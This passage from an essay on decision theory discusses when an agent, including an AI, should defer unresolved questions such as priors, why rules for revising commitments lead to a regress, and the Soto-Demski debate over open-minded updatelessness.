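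The case for deferral is strongest for questions that no test can settle and that help define what a serious mistake would be. An AI might surpass people at every task with checkable answers and still have no good way to set a prior about distant agents it will never observe. To rely on its methods' success in many other areas, it would have to assume that this success carries over to setting such a prior, which is part of what it needs to find out.

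An agent also can't avoid such questions by leaving them to wiser successors. The successors will get their first opinions from the agent that made them, and those opinions will affect which arguments they find convincing. Christiano's proposal to build systems that defer to human judgement faces a similar difficulty. So the agent has to do some of the thinking before it defers, if only to decide what would count as better understanding. Delay also puts an agent under pressure at a disadvantage, as it does the undecided prospector when the neighbour wants the spring.

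### The rule for revising

A rule for revising commitments is itself a commitment, and it may also be mistaken. Suppose an agent commits to doing whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted at the start. It defines the wiser version as one that knows of every possibility the agent has since discovered and sets priors by the agent's latest principles. If the agent decides years later that rational agents shouldn't have priors at all, its rule still requires it to reset its prior.

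The agent could add a second rule for revising the first, but the same question would arise about the second. If it stops adding rules at some point, it is closed-minded about the last one. If every rule is open to revision, other agents have less reason to rely on its commitments, and it loses some of what it hoped to gain by making them.

Soto sees no general way to escape the trade-off between learning and commitment. In the comments on *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski answers that an agent can have some of each, for example by paying Omega a limited number of times. Soto agrees that an agent can respond to a fact in some decisions and ignore it in others, but maintains that it must do one or the other in any single decision. They differ mainly about what to study next. Soto favours looking for kinds of information that are usually safe to learn in the actual world, while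 Demski thinks that general theories with simplifying assumptions can still guide the design of AI systems.

Even with the regress, some commitments are riskier than others. Alice's resolution to go straight is good or bad depending on p, which she may badly misjudge. The scarecrow pill helps, or at least does no harm, for every value of c, provided the prospector's bargaining doesn't change. An agent that has to commit before it has finished thinking can start with commitments like the pill, whose value depends least on the questions it hasn't answered yet.
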